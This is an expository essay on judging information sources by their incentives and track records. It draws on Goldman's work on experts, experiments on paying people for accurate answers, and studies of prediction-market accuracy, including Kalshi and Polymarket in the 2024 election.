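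Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree when the novice can't assess many of the statements in their arguments. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the arguments themselves, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, interests and biases, and track records. Some philosophers hold that people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have a stronger reason not to. Goldman answers that this doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, because the novice can't believe both. If only one expert has a reason to lie and the novice has nothing else to go on, Goldman thinks the novice is justified in trusting the other.

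As evidence that interests matter, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published research on new cancer drugs. Conclusions were unfavorable in 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of studies with drug company sponsors. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies might pay mainly for studies of drugs that already look promising. If the drugs were equally good in both groups and the nonprofit studies were always right, company studies must have avoided unfavorable conclusions about at least 33 of every 38 bad drugs. The likelihood ratio for a company study that isn't unfavorable would then be at most 38/33, or about 1.15.

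Sperber and colleagues argue that other people are mistaken no more often than we are, so the main problem with believing them is their interests and honesty. A reliable informant has to be both competent and benevolent, and the same person can be benevolent in one situation and not in another. Their example is Joan, whom you can generally trust about Japanese prints, "but less so when she is selling one herself". They add that adjusting trust this finely takes mental effort, so people often rely on general impressions instead. An assistant might be able to make this effort more often than a busy person can.

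Motives also matter for arguments that an assistant can check, because an author chooses what to leave out. A lobbyist's report might cite twelve studies accurately and omit a thirteenth that undercuts its conclusion. The assistant could verify every sentence and still be misled, so the lobbyist's interest in the conclusion is a good reason to look for omitted studies.

### What a motive adds to a track record

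A more serious objection is that an assistant that knows how often a source has been right seems to have no further use for the source's motives. Goldman suggests that past records may be a novice's best evidence, and he explains how a novice can judge them. Almost nobody today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether a prediction was right.

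We can use the house seller example to measure what knowing her motive adds. Suppose she sells many houses, and half of them have safe roofs. She correctly describes 95% of the safe roofs and 45% of the unsafe ones, so she is right 70% of the time. An assistant could treat her statements in several ways.

| How the assistant treats her statements | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Ignores them and always says 50% | 0.250 |
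| Trusts them as an honest report of the inspection | 0.250 |
| Knows only that she is right 70% of the time | 0.210 |
| Knows how often, and in which direction, she shades the truth | 0.197 |
| Believes she is trying to scare buyers off | 0.268 |

Trusting her completely is exactly as bad as ignoring her. Knowing her overall record brings most of the improvement, and knowing the direction of her motive adds a little more. But the motive would add nothing to a record detailed enough to show that she was right 63% of the time when she said "safe" and 90% of the time when she said "unsafe".

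So the objection is correct for sources with long and detailed records. Few sources have them, and for the rest the assistant has to combine what it knows about the individual with what it knows about similar sources. Suppose sources with a certain kind of stake are right 80% of the time on average, and the assistant counts this as 20 past cases, 16 of them correct. One member of the class has been right 60 times out of 100. The combined estimate is

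(16 + 60) / (20 + 100) = 76 / 120 = 63%

The estimate depends mostly on the source's own record, and the source's membership of the class raises it by only three points. If the source had been right three times out of five, which is also 60%, the estimate would be 19/25, or 76%. With 600 correct out of 1,000, it would be just over 60%.

The number 20 reflects how alike the sources in the class are. In the usual Bayesian method, using 20 means assuming that their accuracy varies around 80% with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. The class average should count for hundreds of cases if the sources were nearly identical, but only two or three if they differed widely. An assistant could estimate the right number from the sources in the class that have long records.

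The stake therefore matters most when a source has few resolved cases. It also matters when incentives have changed. If a meteorologist with 15 good years at a public agency goes to work for a firm that sells storm shutters, her record describes how she forecast under her old incentives. When outcomes are distant, as with forecasts of sea level in 2100, there is no record to use. But people who make such forecasts rarely have much of a stake in accuracy either, because they won't live to be rewarded for it. An assistant can often still find out who is paying them now and for which conclusion.

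Records can also mislead. Taleb and Sandis argue that someone who shares in the gains but not the losses, and whom others judge only on past performance, has an incentive to choose positions that usually win a little but occasionally lose a huge amount, so her record looks excellent until a large loss occurs. *The Probability Conflation* (2023) makes a similar point in reply to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, who had challenged Taleb's side to publish the results of their own trading strategies. It argues that, unlike points in a soccer game, trading records can hide the risk of rare losses. This is a fair reason to look at incentives as well as records, but it also makes it harder to test whether people with stakes are more accurate about rare disasters, since a test would have to rely on the same kind of record.

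### Whether an assistant can recognize a stake

In the table, an assistant does worst when it mistakes the direction of the seller's motive. It does better if it ignores her, so it matters a good deal whether assistants can identify motives and stakes.

A bet doesn't always reveal what the bettor believes, even though bets look like the easiest case. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* quotes the economist Noah Smith, who points out that the risk of a bet depends on everything else the bettor owns. Suppose the Tampa homeowner buys 10,000 hurricane contracts at 24 cents each. She will receive $10,000 if a major hurricane hits Florida, when she is most likely to need it for repairs. She might do this even if she thought the chance was 18%, accepting an expected loss of $600 in exchange for insurance. An assistant that read her purchase as a forecast of at least 24% would be wrong.

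In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok concedes that bets reveal beliefs "usually but not necessarily". He recalls that Smith once arranged bets with two people so that he couldn't lose, so the bets didn't reveal what he thought. Tabarrok argues that such cases are rare because most bets are hard to offset elsewhere. In the same exchange, Cowen compares small personal bets to sports loyalties, because people mostly win or lose pride on them. In Econlib's *bets beat the market epistemically*, Caplan grants that isolated bets prove nothing, but holds that a long record of winning them is a strong sign of good judgment. That is surely right, but an assistant that relies on such a record is again weighting sources by track record rather than by incentives.

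Tabarrok's argument also counts against Taleb's advice to ask what forecasters own. He says there are far more possible futures than assets to buy, so portfolios reveal at most a few coarse beliefs. We learn almost nothing about what someone expects from the hurricane season by seeing that she keeps her savings in an index fund.

Most web pages have no bet or portfolio to examine. In *News Error Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson observes that for centuries news publishers could have posted bonds payable to anyone who proved a story false, but few have done so. He suspects that readers don't much care about accuracy. If he is right, an assistant will only occasionally find an explicit stake and will mostly compare authors by their conflicts of interest.

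The premise that sources won't adapt is also weaker than the seller's case suggests, because that case assumed her habits stayed fixed. If buyers start to give extra weight to admissions, a clever seller will admit to a cracked tile so that they believe her about the rafters. A pundit could likewise post a ten-dollar bet to look committed. Neither the admission nor the bet risks much, so the assistant would have to learn to discount them.

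### Several sources with one origin

Weighting each source correctly still isn't enough if the assistant then adds the weights of sources that copied one another, like the columnist who had only read the agency's revision. Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to show when a second source adds anything. Let X and Y be two sources that both assert a claim. The likelihood ratio for the pair is the ratio for X alone, multiplied by

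P(Y agrees, given that X asserts the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X asserts the claim and it is false)

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, this fraction equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. So a newspaper that reprints 40% of an agency's announcements, chosen without regard to their truth, adds no more evidence than one that reprints them all. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector.

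If two websites repeat the weather agency's August revision, an assistant that treats all three sources as independent multiplies its odds by 64 instead of 4, and its probability rises from 20% to 94% instead of 50%. If one of the websites employed a meteorologist who let through 80% of the agency's sound revisions and only 40% of its mistaken ones, her agreement would double the odds, and the assistant should go from 50% to 67%.

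A stake in accuracy can also make a second-hand source valuable. An insurer that borrows the agency's figure has a reason to check it first, because it will pay for any mistakes. If it does check, its agreement is some evidence that the figure is right. But if it uses the figure because every other insurer does, its agreement adds no more evidence than a reprint would, even if a billion dollars of claims depend on the figure.

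An assistant usually can't see who copied whom. Goldman reports the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that we should assume experts reach their views independently unless we have evidence to the contrary. Goldman rejects it because people in the same field often share teachers and influences. His caution also applies to sources with something at stake. A trader, an insurer and a columnist may all have started from the agency's seasonal forecast, so an assistant that finds them in agreement should look for that forecast before counting them as three independent sources.

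## Whether paying people for accuracy makes them more accurate

Researchers can test whether a stake in accuracy makes people more accurate by changing the reward and keeping the task the same. Comparing insurers with columnists can't settle the question, because insurers also have actuaries and decades of claims records.

A reward for accuracy could work in four ways. People might put in more effort, or report their beliefs more honestly. The reward might attract people who know more. And in a market, where past winnings pay for future trades, it might give more influence to people who have been right before.

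### Real money against play money

In *Prediction Markets* (2004), Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues compared two exchanges where people trade contracts on future events. Traders used play money on NewsFutures and bet their own money on TradeSports, an Irish exchange. The researchers recorded the last price before noon on game day for 208 professional American football games in the fall of 2003. About 100 people traded each game on NewsFutures, and each contract on TradeSports drew about $7,500 in trades.

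Both exchanges had a Brier score of 0.219, while always predicting 50% would have scored 0.25. The lead author was chief executive of NewsFutures and had a commercial interest in this result. But the two prices for a game differed by only 3.4 points on average, so neither exchange could have been much more accurate than the other.

Money may still explain why the play-money prices were so accurate. Servan-Schreiber and his colleagues acknowledge that large betting markets and heavy press coverage had already given people reasons to dig up information about the teams. NewsFutures traders could use that information without risking money. So the experiment shows that play-money markets can be as accurate as real-money ones when other people have money at stake, but not what would happen if nobody did. The traders don't seem to have just copied bookmakers' odds, since prices on the two exchanges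 differed. Wolk and Peeters (2012), in *Incentives In Prediction Markets*, similarly found that play-money and real-money prices often failed to move together during the 2008 American presidential election.

Real money has done better on some other questions. In *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets*, Gruca, Berg and Cipriano summarize a comparison by Rosenbloom and Notz, who found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets at predicting whether the Dow Jones stock index would rise or fall each day. Real-money markets also did better on a small set of other events, including tennis, golf and politics, but not on baseball, basketball or hockey. Rosenbloom and Notz suggested that published odds help play-money traders keep up on sports, while people with better information about other events trade in real-money markets, where they can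 profit from it. But bookmakers also quote odds on tennis and golf, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Gruca and his colleagues ran their own comparison of play-money and real-money markets, using forecasts of the box office revenue of 19 films. They measured error as the gap between forecast and actual revenue divided by the average of the two. The average error was 0.31 for the play-money Hollywood Stock Exchange and 0.41 for the real-money Iowa Electronic Market, a difference just short of statistical significance. The night before *Tears of the Sun* opened, the Iowa price implied an 87% chance that the film would earn more than $60 million in four weeks. It earned $41 million, and a contract on the correct range had been selling for about three cents.

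However, this was a weak test of whether money improves accuracy. Only people with university ties could trade on the Iowa market, and for nine of the films all the traders were business students whom the organizers had given $5 or $10 each. The Hollywood exchange was open to anyone and had more than a million registered players.

Comparing real-money and play-money contracts on the same exchange avoids many of these problems. In *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets*, Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy (2010) analyzed 44,169 trades on iPredict, which offered both. Over all trades, the play-money contracts were slightly but not significantly more accurate. Among contracts on identical events, the real-money ones were significantly more accurate. The matched comparison is better evidence, because the overall figures mix easy events with hard ones. It suggests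 that money makes prices more accurate, but it doesn't show whether this happens because traders work harder or because better traders take part.

### How past accuracy buys influence

One advantage of play money over real money is that players can't bring in more from outside. NewsFutures gave each new trader the same small allowance and topped it up if it ran low. By 2003 some skilled traders had up to 20,000 times the starting amount, which gave them correspondingly more influence over prices.

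Suppose Ana and Ben start with 100 points each and trade on a series of games in which the favorite has an 80% chance of winning. Ana says 80% every time and Ben says 50%. If both bet so that their points grow as fast as possible in the long run, the price is the average of their beliefs weighted by their points, so it starts at 65%. When the favorite wins, the ratio of Ana's points to Ben's is multiplied by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. When the favorite loses, the multiplier is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. After ten games, eight of them won by the favorite, the ratio is

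1.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 6.9

The price is now about 76%. Neither trader has learned anything, but the market has become more accurate because Ana's opinion counts for more.

The same thing happens with real money, unless Ben keeps replacing his losses from his salary. Servan-Schreiber and his colleagues point out that wealth in a real-money market can come from an inheritance or from skills unrelated to forecasting.

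The evidence for this effect is weaker than the mathematical argument for it. In the football experiment, the researchers also looked at a public contest in which nearly 2,000 people gave probabilities for the same games. The equally weighted average of their forecasts scored 0.227, slightly worse than either exchange. That fits the theory, but the contest entrants and the exchange traders were different people, which could also explain the gap.

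If influence on a play-money exchange passes to better forecasters, the exchange's forecasts should improve as it ages. Gruca and his colleagues checked the Hollywood exchange's forecasts for 568 films and found average errors of 0.37 in 1999, 0.30 in 2000, 0.33 in 2001 and 0.36 in 2002, with no significant trend. They suggest that newcomers may have diluted the better traders' influence, since the number of registered players grew from 350,000 in 1999 to over a million by May 2003. That is plausible, but the results don't clearly show that a shift in influence improved these forecasts.

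### What extra effort achieves

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested how much large financial incentives improve people's answers. They gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi questions that people commonly get wrong. Some students could earn a $1.30 bonus for a correct answer, while others could earn $130, more than the median student's monthly income.

One question uses the same arithmetic as the hurricane example. Among women screened at age 40, 1% have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. The prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 80/9.6, so a woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. When researchers posed questions like this as probabilities, about 11% of answers were within five percentage points of the correct figure with the small bonus and about 8% with the large one.

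The students offered the large bonus did try harder, taking 39% longer to answer across all the tasks. But they did significantly better only on puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong and easy to check. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. The share of correct answers to such puzzles rose from 38% to about 48%.

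Enke and his colleagues asked 68 economists and students trained in experimental economics to predict the results. On average, the respondents wrongly expected the larger bonus to improve performance by about 25%.

These results are good evidence that large stakes don't make people reason better. They are weaker evidence about whether stakes improve research, because the students had only the questions to work from. A trader who spends 40% longer on a hurricane contract can use the extra time to read the latest ocean temperatures, but if she doesn't understand base rates, she may misinterpret those temperatures however much money she has at stake.

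### What payment does to honesty

Payment has a clearer effect on people who would rather give an answer they don't believe. In surveys, American Democrats and Republicans often disagree about plain facts, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, tested whether the two sides believed their answers. In 2008 they asked 419 partisans factual questions and gave some of them an entry in a $200 prize draw for each correct answer. Payment shrank the gap between the parties by 55%, although a correct answer was worth only about 17 cents on average. In a second experiment, in 2012, payments of 10 cents to a dollar shrank the gap by about 60%.

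Their model shows why part of the gap might remain even if both sides believe the same things. Suppose a Democrat thinks that the answer flattering her party has probability p of being correct. She values being right at 1, and gets an extra benefit c from supporting her party. If the researchers add a payment worth I for a correct answer, she gives the flattering answer when

c > (1 + I)(1 − 2p)

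If she thinks the flattering answer has only a 20% chance of being correct, a payment of I = 1 raises the threshold from 0.6 to 1.2, and she may switch to the other answer. If she has no idea and puts the chance at 50%, the threshold is zero whatever the payment. Both answers are equally likely to earn her the money, so she may as well support her party.

The researchers therefore offered some participants in the second experiment a smaller payment for admitting that they didn't know. When both payments were offered, the gap was about 80% smaller than when neither was. So the payments revealed that some participants didn't know the answer, as well as that some had answered insincerely. In the version published in 2015, Bullock and colleagues conclude that Americans know little about politics but often recognize that they don't know.

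Asking people to be accurate can help too. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, surveyed 1,511 Americans about the economy in 2008. They offered a third of the respondents $2 for each correct answer and showed another third a message stressing that the research depended on accurate answers. Both treatments significantly reduced partisan differences. The columnist in the hurricane example might likewise give a calmer estimate if a friend asked her whether to buy shutters. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume she believes what she wrote in her column.

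Payment can also make people less honest when they otherwise have no reason to lie. Danz and colleagues told students the probability that a computer had selected a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked them to report it. A student who reported r had a 1 − (1 − r)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − r² chance if it was blue. When the true probability of red was 80%, a student's chances of winning were as follows:

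| Report | If the urn is red | If the urn is blue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |

A student has the best overall chance of winning if she reports honestly, but reporting 70% lowers that chance by only one percentage point, worth eight cents, and gives her a much better chance of winning if the urn turns out to be blue. Students who saw the figures often shifted their reports toward the middle. Those who didn't see them made substantially fewer false reports, with no systematic bias. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reported error rates above 40% among students who saw the incentives, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth.

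Danz and his colleagues cite several earlier studies in which asking people for their beliefs worked better with payment than without, so they don't conclude that researchers should stop paying. But in an online experiment for *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found that complex payment schemes don't always produce better data than a simple unpaid question. Payment seems to help honesty most when people have something to gain from misreporting their beliefs.

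### Prizes for the best forecaster

Forecasting contests often give prizes only to the top few entrants. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* points out that finishing near the top is a different goal from being as accurate as possible, especially when there are few questions.

Suppose 100 people enter a contest on ten games, and the lowest average Brier score wins. Everyone correctly believes that each favorite has a 70% chance. If they all forecast 70%, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 1% chance of getting the prize. If one entrant instead forecasts 100% for every favorite, she beats the rest when at least nine favorites win, which happens 15% of the time. Her expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30, but her chance of getting the prize is 15 times higher. With 100 games, she would need at least 86 favorites to win, and her chance would fall well below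 one in a thousand.

She would do even better against opponents this uniform by saying 71%, which wins the contest whenever at least eight favorites win. But if other entrants also exaggerate a little, she has to exaggerate more to stand out.

Organizers can restore the incentive for honesty by awarding the prize through a weighted lottery. With n entrants, each one's chance of winning could be

(1 + average Brier score of the others − own Brier score) / n

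An entrant now does best by minimizing her expected Brier score, so she should report what she believes. But skill barely raises her chance of winning. If two entrants score 0.16 and 0.25, the better one wins only 54.5% of the time, so she has little reason to spend a week on research.

Play-money exchanges are partly contests themselves. The richest NewsFutures traders could bid for real prizes at the end of each month, which may have encouraged some to take long shots. The exchange's prices were slightly more extreme than those on TradeSports, but no less accurate. An assistant should be more careful with individual contest winners than with exchange prices. If a forecaster advertises that she won a contest with ten questions, the assistant should look for her scores on other questions before giving her forecasts much weight.

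### Who chooses to take part

Experiments that recruit people first and set their pay afterward can't show whether higher pay would have attracted better forecasters. The students in Nairobi agreed to take part before they heard about the bonus.

The market comparisons offer only hints about whether selection matters, because none of them separates it from the other effects. Rosenbloom and Notz argued that losing traders eventually run out of real money and leave, whereas play-money exchanges keep them. The Iowa market shut out most people who might have known something about a film, such as cinema managers, so it couldn't benefit much from attracting better-informed traders. Its poor results are what we would expect if selection matters, but they could also have other causes, such as the inexperience of students trading with the organizers' money.

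For an assistant, it matters whether an author chose her stake or had it imposed on her. A meteorologist who leaves her agency to trade hurricane contracts with her savings shows that she expects to beat the market, which is evidence in her favor if she can judge her own ability at all. If the agency instead ties a bonus to the accuracy of its seasonal forecast, every meteorologist there gets a stake regardless of her skill. The bonus might lead them to check more data, but the Nairobi results give little reason to expect them to reason better about the data they already have.

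## Prediction market prices

Prediction markets should be the strongest case for weighting sources by their stakes, because a trader who holds a contract until it settles loses money if she misjudged it. The markets also leave a public record, so researchers can check how accurate the prices have been.

### How trading produces a price

On Kalshi and Polymarket, traders post offers and the exchange matches them. Suppose one trader offers 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if a candidate wins, and another offers 40 cents for one that pays a dollar if the candidate loses. Their offers add up to a dollar, so the exchange can give each of them a contract and later pay the dollar to whoever was right. The latest price of the first contract is now 60 cents, and it will change as others trade.

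In a small market there may be nobody to trade with. Some exchanges therefore use a formula invented by Hanson, which always quotes a price and raises it after each purchase. If a trader moves the price from p to r and holds her contracts to the end, her profit is

b × ln(r / p) if the event happens, and b × ln((1 − r) / (1 − p)) if it doesn't

where b sets how much money it takes to move the price. This is a strictly proper scoring rule, so she expects to gain most by moving the price to exactly what she believes. If b is $100 and she moves the price from 50% to 60%, she wins $18 or loses $22. If she is right that the chance is 60%, her average profit is only $2, which won't pay for much research.

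A prediction market's price can differ from the average opinion of its traders. Suppose 100 traders have $100 each. Sixty of them think the chance is 62% and forty think it is 10%, so the average opinion is about 41%. If each trader bets all $100 on the side they prefer, the price settles at 60 cents, because $6,000 buys 10,000 "yes" contracts at 60 cents and $4,000 buys 10,000 "no" contracts at 40 cents. In the earlier example, the price was a wealth-weighted average of Ana's and Ben's opinions only because of how they sized their bets.

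Economists who studied the Iowa Electronic Markets proposed in 1992 that the typical trader has ordinary biases, but that a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price. If they were right, a market could be accurate even if most of its traders were not. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) tested their proposal on a much larger exchange.

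### The 2024 election on Kalshi

Kalshi gave the two researchers anonymized records of its election trading from October 4, 2024, when it first listed such contracts, to election day on November 5. Purchases totaled $338 million. The traders didn't resemble the voters, as 86% were men and half were under 30. Critics had argued that this mismatch made market prices favor Donald Trump. But the money came from areas that had voted only 28% Republican on average, so if people had bet on the candidate their neighbors preferred, the price would have leaned toward Kamala Harris.

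Crane and Strumpf compared daily prices with three forecasting models based on polls. These are some of the average Brier scores for the final month, where lower is better:

| Forecaster | National race | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
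| Silver Bulletin (model) | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| The Economist (model) | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |
| FiveThirtyEight (model) | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |

The national scores aren't decisive because they depend on a single event. Kalshi's price for Trump averaged about 57 cents, and a 57% forecast of something that happens scores 0.43², or 0.185. If Harris had won, Kalshi would have scored about 0.32 and the models, which stayed close to 50%, would still have scored about 0.25. Trump also won all seven battleground states, probably for related reasons, so they aren't seven separate tests. Kalshi beat FiveThirtyEight by only 0.004 in the Senate races, which are a better test because each party won some of the close ones.

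Traders could also read the models before they traded, so even if the market clearly outperformed them, that would show only that traders added something to the models, not that an assistant could do without the models.

FiveThirtyEight did better than Kalshi in the House districts. Kalshi opened those contracts six days before the election, and they drew $236,000 in total, or about $10,000 each. Someone who bought a contract every day in each district, on whichever side FiveThirtyEight rated more likely than Kalshi did, would have earned 58 cents per dollar. The same strategy would have lost 92 cents per dollar in the national race. Crane and Strumpf think the House contracts had too little money in them to attract careful traders, though they admit the sample is too small to rule out bad luck that week.

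Older betting markets provide some evidence beyond a single election. According to earlier work by Strumpf and Paul Rhode, betting markets in New York favored the eventual winner in all but one of the 15 presidential elections from 1884 to 1940. The New York bettors were also not typical of voters. Of the bettors from 1900 whom Crane and Strumpf could trace, 44% were bankers or brokers.

### Who set the price

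People who made only one trade on Kalshi put 73% of their money on Harris and lost 56 cents per dollar. They were 13% of users but supplied only 0.1% of the volume. Traders with more than 5,000 trades were 0.2% of users but supplied 79% of the volume. They put 64% of their money on Trump and earned 1.5 cents per dollar traded.

Crane and Strumpf used the vote in each trader's zip code as a rough guide to the trader's politics. Among people who had made one trade, Republicans put money on Republican contracts about seven percentage points more often than Democrats did. Among people who had made more than 100 trades, there was no such gap.

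This is good evidence that heavy traders' politics didn't distort the price, but weaker evidence that a stake in the outcome made them accurate. Among people with more than 100 trades, those who had bought both sides of the same contract accounted for about four-fifths of the volume. Many of them were probably acting as dealers, buying at 56 cents and selling at 57, and may have had little at stake in who won. Their stake in accuracy was indirect, since a dealer who quotes a bad price loses money to anyone who knows better. The heavy traders who mostly took one side won more often than their prices implied, about 60% of the time instead of 51%, but one election isn't enough to distinguish skill from luck.

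The information in Kalshi's price may also have come from other platforms. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) applied a standard measure from stock market research to nine betting platforms during the same election. They attributed nearly 85% of price discovery (the incorporation of new information into prices) to Polymarket and the British exchange Betfair. Some of Kalshi's heavy traders may have kept its price in line with Polymarket's. That would make Kalshi's price more accurate, but an assistant that finds a price of 58% on both exchanges has something closer to one independent source than two.

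Kalshi, which supplied the trading records, profits if people believe its prices are accurate. It could have withheld records it expected to look bad, and nobody can check the results about individual traders without the same data. The Brier scores are easier to trust because other researchers can collect the prices and the models' forecasts themselves. The paper also reports that Kalshi did worse than Polymarket in the national race and worse than FiveThirtyEight in the House. Kalshi wouldn't have wanted these results, so an assistant can give them more weight than the paper's broad conclusion that financial incentives explain the market's accuracy.

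### Why another study ranked the exchanges differently

In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang (2025) studied more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the same campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of the markets on PredictIt predicted the right outcome, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. This counts against the argument from stakes, because PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract. However, PredictIt was the least accurate exchange in Crane and Strumpf's national comparison.

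Much of the disagreement comes from which questions each study counted. Clinton and Huang included every active political market, and Kalshi and especially Polymarket listed many odd ones, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech. Suppose two exchanges each predict 95% of elections and 60% of odd markets correctly. If elections make up 90% of the first exchange's markets and 20% of the second's, the first will be correct 91.5% of the time and the second 67%.

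The mix of questions explains only part of the difference. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), the gap between Kalshi and Polymarket was no longer significant once Clinton and Huang accounted for the types of market, but PredictIt was still ahead. The scoring method may also matter, because the Brier score distinguishes between prices that a count of correct calls treats as equally good. For example, PredictIt's price for Trump averaged 53% over the final month, while the exchanges without a cap averaged between 57% and 60%.

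An assistant choosing between two prices for the same race should care most about comparisons on the same race. In those comparisons, PredictIt did clearly worse in the national contest, slightly worse in two battleground states and about equally well in two Senate races. These results are weak evidence that the cap hurt accuracy, but its effect on traders is a little easier to see. In PredictIt's 2016 presidential market, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats 36%, a much wider gap than on Kalshi. Crane and Strumpf argue that the cap stopped unbiased traders from betting enough to outweigh everyone else.

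Clinton and Huang also found that traders missed easy profits. If a Trump contract and a Harris contract cost 97 cents together, anyone who buys both makes three cents whichever candidate wins. The two prices should add up to a dollar, but Good Authority reports that they didn't on 62 of the 65 days before the election. Fees could have exceeded the profit from small gaps, so the prices weren't necessarily far wrong. But Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 points above Kalshi's in the final month, and an assistant shouldn't treat a difference of that size as news.

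### When 70 cents doesn't mean 70%

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to check whether contracts at a given price paid out as often as the price implied. For each subject and length of time before the outcome, he fitted the formula

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds implied by the price

If a is 0 and b is 1, the price is a well-calibrated probability. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, and if it is below 1, they are too extreme.

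For political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a week from the outcome, b was 1.83. If we ignore a, a price of 70 cents implies odds of 2.33, which are adjusted to 2.33^1.83, or about 4.7. This gives a probability of 83%, while a price of 10 cents gives about 2%. Researchers have long seen this bias toward long shots at racetracks, where people pay too much for a small chance of a large payout. Weather contracts had the opposite bias in the last hours. With three to six hours left, b was 0.73, so a price of 70 cents meant a probability of about 65%. Sports prices were close to right during the last week before the outcome, but b was 1.74 for sports contracts with more than a month to run.

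An assistant shouldn't automatically adjust a political price of 70% to 83%, because the direction of the error is more believable than its size. Many political contracts pay out on the same night for the same reasons, so millions of trades may reflect only a few independent outcomes. When Le allowed for this, his margins of error grew roughly fiftyfold, and about half of the variation in b turned out to be noise. Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50%, but this is only partly independent evidence because many of its contracts covered the same elections.

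Bigger trades weren't better calibrated either. In Kalshi's political markets, b was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. Le doesn't claim to know why, and the pattern was much less certain on Polymarket.

### Whether and when

A price can also mislead because it applies only to a particular deadline. The United States struck Iran on February 28, 2026. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) reports that a week earlier Polymarket had 25 contracts open on whether it would, each with its own deadline. The contract for February 28 cost 20 cents, the one for March 31 cost 63 cents, and the one for December 31 cost 75 cents. Asked how likely a strike was, an assistant could have quoted any of the three.

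A strike by February 28 would also count for the later deadlines, so the prices make sense only together. Traders gave a 20% chance to a strike by the end of February, 43% to one in March, 12% to one from April to December, and 25% to no strike that year. The 20-cent price reflected doubt about the date much more than doubt that a strike would happen.

Fan and colleagues also found that, for unscheduled geopolitical events that did happen, the most heavily traded contract stood at 50 cents or more one day before the first news report in 56% of cases. The same was true of all 51 central bank interest rate decisions, whose dates were known in advance. The researchers estimate that only about an eighth of the information in the geopolitical prices was about timing.

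The 56% is consistent with accurate prices, because if events priced at 30 cents happen 30% of the time, some of the events that happen will have been at 30 cents the day before. But it shows why Polymarket's advertised accuracy of 90% a month ahead is a poor guide to how much warning its prices give. Someone who always answered "no" on its yes-or-no markets would have been right 74% of the time.

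### Events that are years away

When an exchange pays no interest, a trader who buys a contract on a distant event gives up what her money could have earned elsewhere. If she could have earned 4% a year, a certain payout of one dollar in five years is worth 1/1.04⁵ dollars today, or about 82 cents. She won't pay 90 cents for the contract, even if she has no doubt that the event will happen.

Nor will she correct every price that is too high. If the true chance is 50%, each side of the contract is worth 41 cents to her. She buys "yes" when it costs less than 41 cents, and "no" when it costs less than 41 cents, which means that "yes" costs more than 59. Anywhere in between, she does better by leaving her money in the bank. For a true chance q, the range of prices that she ignores runs from

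0.82q to 0.82q + 0.18

Even an impossible event could therefore stay at 18 cents, and a reader would mistake that price for a real risk. The problem becomes negligible over short periods. At 4%, a month's wait costs about a third of a cent on the dollar, so lost interest can't explain the errors Le found in political prices a week before the outcome.

### Markets against unpaid forecasters and surveys

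In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a prediction market or to state probabilities in a poll, and asked both groups about 261 geopolitical events. The market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll. But the most accurate forecasts came from teams of up to 15 people, after the researchers gave more weight to forecasters with better track records, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*.

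The traders competed only for a place in a ranking and had no money at stake, so the experiment compares two ways of combining opinions but doesn't test whether having money at stake makes forecasts more accurate. It supports the use of track records. A market gradually gives more influence to people who have been right, because they win money from the others, but a researcher can weight people by their track records directly. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found that market prices combined with people's stated beliefs were more accurate than prices alone, so an assistant that has both should use both.

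A later comparison favored a market with small payments. In *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*, Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi gave each trader €10 to start with and let the traders keep what they made. They compared the market's prices with forecasts from Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, two websites that combine volunteers' forecasts. The market had a Brier score of 0.046 and the websites 0.073 (lower is better). However, nearly nine-tenths of that gap comes from six forecasts about Argentina's 2023 presidential election. On the other 18 forecasts, the market scored about 0.018 and the websites about 0.022.

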